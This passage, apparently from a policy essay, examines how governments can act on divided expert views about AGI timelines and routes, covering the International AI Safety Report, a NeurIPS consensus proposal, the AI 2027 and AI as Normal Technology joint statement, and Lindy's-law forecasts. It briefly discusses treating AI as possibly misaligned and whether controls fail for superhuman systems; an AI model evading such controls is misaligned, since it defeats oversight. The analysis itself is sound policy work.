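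False balance is harder to identify in the dispute over AGI because nobody knows what a fair balance would be. A hearing with one supporter of scaling and one critic would give the supporter too much weight if the AAAI's mostly academic sample is representative, and perhaps too little if company researchers know more. There seems to be no documented case of official advice that clearly got this balance wrong. A two-person debate would also mislead by focusing on what divides the speakers. LeCun and Amodei, for example, would spend the hour on language models, and the official might never learn whether they agree that large training runs are needed.

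### A range or a consensus

The International AI Safety Report does not overstate how much experts agree. Governments commissioned it at a summit in Britain in 2023, and 96 experts wrote the 2025 edition, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. The 2026 edition describes possible futures up to 2030 in which progress slows down, continues at its recent pace or speeds up as AI contributes to its own development.

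Reporting a range is honest when experts are this divided, and it shows the extreme estimates. But an official choosing between the two rules needs to know whether $q$ is above or below 58%, and a range from 20% to 90% doesn't settle that, so most of the decision is left to the reader. The official could still use the range to look for measures that do reasonably well at both ends.

Bommasani wants the field to go further and try to form a consensus, which he defines as general agreement among experts based on rigorous evidence built up over time. He thinks no existing body has the job of producing one. The safety report mainly gathers evidence, and its teams already spend many months on that. The international AI summits are too political. For example, Vice President Kamala Harris told the first summit in 2023 that the US wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", while her successor,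 J.D. Vance, told another in 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity.

His candidate is NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. It could start with a working group that meets through the year, a special track for papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence, and debates with surveys before and after. He would borrow methods from the IPCC. Its authors reach agreement by discussion instead of voting, use standard terms for degrees of likelihood, and publish dissent where it remains. Governments edit its summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

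Bommasani gives three reasons why disagreement among AI researchers need not prevent this from working. First, climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at the start, and reached consensus through sustained effort. Second, opponents can often find less obvious common ground, such as a need for better measurement. Third, where they can't agree on an answer, they may agree on how to look for one. For example, experts who disagree about how dangerous it is to release a model openly mostly accept that they should ask how much risk this adds to existing risks.

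The first answer is the weakest for AGI, because sustained effort takes time. The IPCC has produced six main reports in 37 years, so one cycle takes longer than the time Amodei thinks is left before AGI. The other two answers are better. They work by leaving the route unsettled, and a government may not need it settled. A consensus at NeurIPS on which tests are trustworthy would be very useful, since the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to run evaluations that reflect the "state of the art" and experts haven't agreed on what that is.

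NeurIPS also has a conflict of interest, because it relies heavily on AI companies for money and many of its attendees work for them. Bommasani thinks it could manage this much as it handles conflicts in reviewing papers. But NeurIPS can't replace its members the way it can replace a reviewer with a conflict, and many of them have built their careers on the dominant route. Bommasani also acknowledges that the IPCC's search for consensus can lead it to play down extreme outcomes, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

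### What two opposed camps agreed on

A smaller group has already tried to find common ground. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect it to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Some of them met at a workshop in July 2025, spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, and Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

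Both camps forecast that AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028, and might still fail at booking a flight in 2029. They also thought "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. The three from *AI 2027* only just agreed, since their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with one of its two harnesses therefore fits both camps' expectations and is weak evidence for either side over the other.

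On policy, the two camps agreed that:

- Developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let current systems control critical infrastructure or weapons.
- The law should require leading developers to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test their systems during and after training.
- Whistleblowers and outside safety researchers need better protection.
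- Governments need enough technical staff to follow what the industry is doing.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The two groups still disagree about the route. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory by scaling language models. They think it would have to learn from real-world use over a long period, which would limit the pace of progress. The *AI 2027* group expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI can do AI research by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also think other controls can manage the danger if alignment fails, whereas the *AI 2027* group expects those controls to stop working as systems become superhuman.

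The joint statement is good evidence that people can agree on measures without agreeing on the route. The agreement is substantive, because independent audits and whistleblower laws would constrain companies that have spent years avoiding both. As one reader pointed out, the statement is also a reply to anyone who uses expert disagreement as an excuse to do nothing. But Eli and colleagues are five experts and a mediator who wanted to find common ground, and none of them holds a view like Byrnes's.

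### How soon a new paradigm could arrive

People who think AGI needs a new paradigm often conclude that it must be far away, and that governments can wait. Scott Alexander, a blogger who also worked on *AI 2027*, challenges this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted $t$ years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance of its lasting more than $x$ further years is

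$$\frac{t}{t+x}$$

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so $t$ is nine years. The formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. He concludes that even someone who rejects language models as a route to AGI should take seriously the possibility of AGI in the next few years.

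The calculation depends on which past breakthroughs are counted. If the field went wrong with the multilayer networks of 1967, the same formula gives a 25% chance of a breakthrough only after about 20 years. Not every new paradigm would lead to AGI, either. If only half would, a 25% chance of a breakthrough means about a 12% chance of AGI. One of Byrnes's readers argued that cheaper computing makes a new method more likely, but thought this argument alone justified a probability of no more than about 25% over ten years. Even so, a 12% chance of AGI in the next few years is large enough to prepare for, and Alexander is right that AGI could come soon even if language models don't lead to it.

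Alexander also thinks the leading companies won't look for a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stops working, he expects them to try the ideas they already have, then use their existing data centres to run whichever succeeds. A compute rule would still cover that outcome, even though language models had failed. In Byrnes's account, the new paradigm comes from researchers experimenting with small models and publishing what they find. A government therefore needs to ask what hardware a new paradigm would run on, as well as whether one is coming.

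Progress within the current paradigm could also outpace governments. Sarma and colleagues report that if the length of tasks AI agents can complete keeps growing as it did from 2019 to 2025, agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s. If the faster recent pace continues, they could do so as early as late 2026 or early 2027, and might then begin to automate AI research. People who expect language models to stall soon have reason to discount these dates. But if the dates are even roughly right, a five-year consensus process would finish long after the decisions it was meant to inform.

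### Whether agreement on measures is enough

Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that help whichever route succeeds. They suggest technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. They think these measures will remain useful if the paradigm changes because they build institutions and don't depend on a particular design. The next table compares such measures on two very different routes.

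| Measure | If AGI needs huge training runs | If AGI needs one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring data centres | Finds the likely developers | Misses most of them |
| Audits of leading companies | Reach the people building AGI | Probably reach the wrong people |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps, since many employees know | Helps less, since the team may be tiny |
| Technical staff in government | Can interpret companies' tests | Could notice an important paper early |
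| Research on giving AI safe goals | Helps if it suits the design | Essential, and must come first |

The first three measures depend on a large, visible organization building AGI, as do the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. This condition holds for several routes but not all. Only the last two measures help much on Byrnes's route, and safety research helps there only if some of it deals with brain-like systems. People who disagree about the route can agree on most of these measures, but mainly because they all assume that a large, visible organization will build AGI.

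Experts may also agree that a measure is worthwhile but disagree about how much burden it justifies. Suppose a rule would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe. Someone who puts that risk at 20% expects the rule to lower it by 2 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 0.2% expects 0.02 points. Both might support the rule if it were a reporting requirement that imposed very little burden. If it delayed new models by a year, the first might still think it worthwhile, but the second would probably think it absurd. The joint statement was easier to sign because it mostly lists measures without specifying how much burden its signatories would accept for them.

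Conditional rules can win support from experts who disagree about the route. Suppose a law would impose strict and expensive controls once AI could do most AI research unaided. A sceptic who gives that a 2% chance in the next five years can support the law because its expected cost over that period is only 2% of the full cost. A believer who gives it an 80% chance expects to bear most of the cost, but can support the law because they think the controls will be needed. Sarma and colleagues suggest similar signals for reassessing plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

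But they are wary of making such signals trigger action automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that its designers expected to last for years, and no single result has led to a dramatic change in policy. After AI crosses a threshold, people tend to argue about whether it mattered, as they did with ARC-AGI-3. A conditional law would therefore need an agreed test and somebody other than the developer to run it. Such a law would help least on Byrnes's route, where he thinks a single training run might go from the first obvious warning sign to superintelligence within a week.
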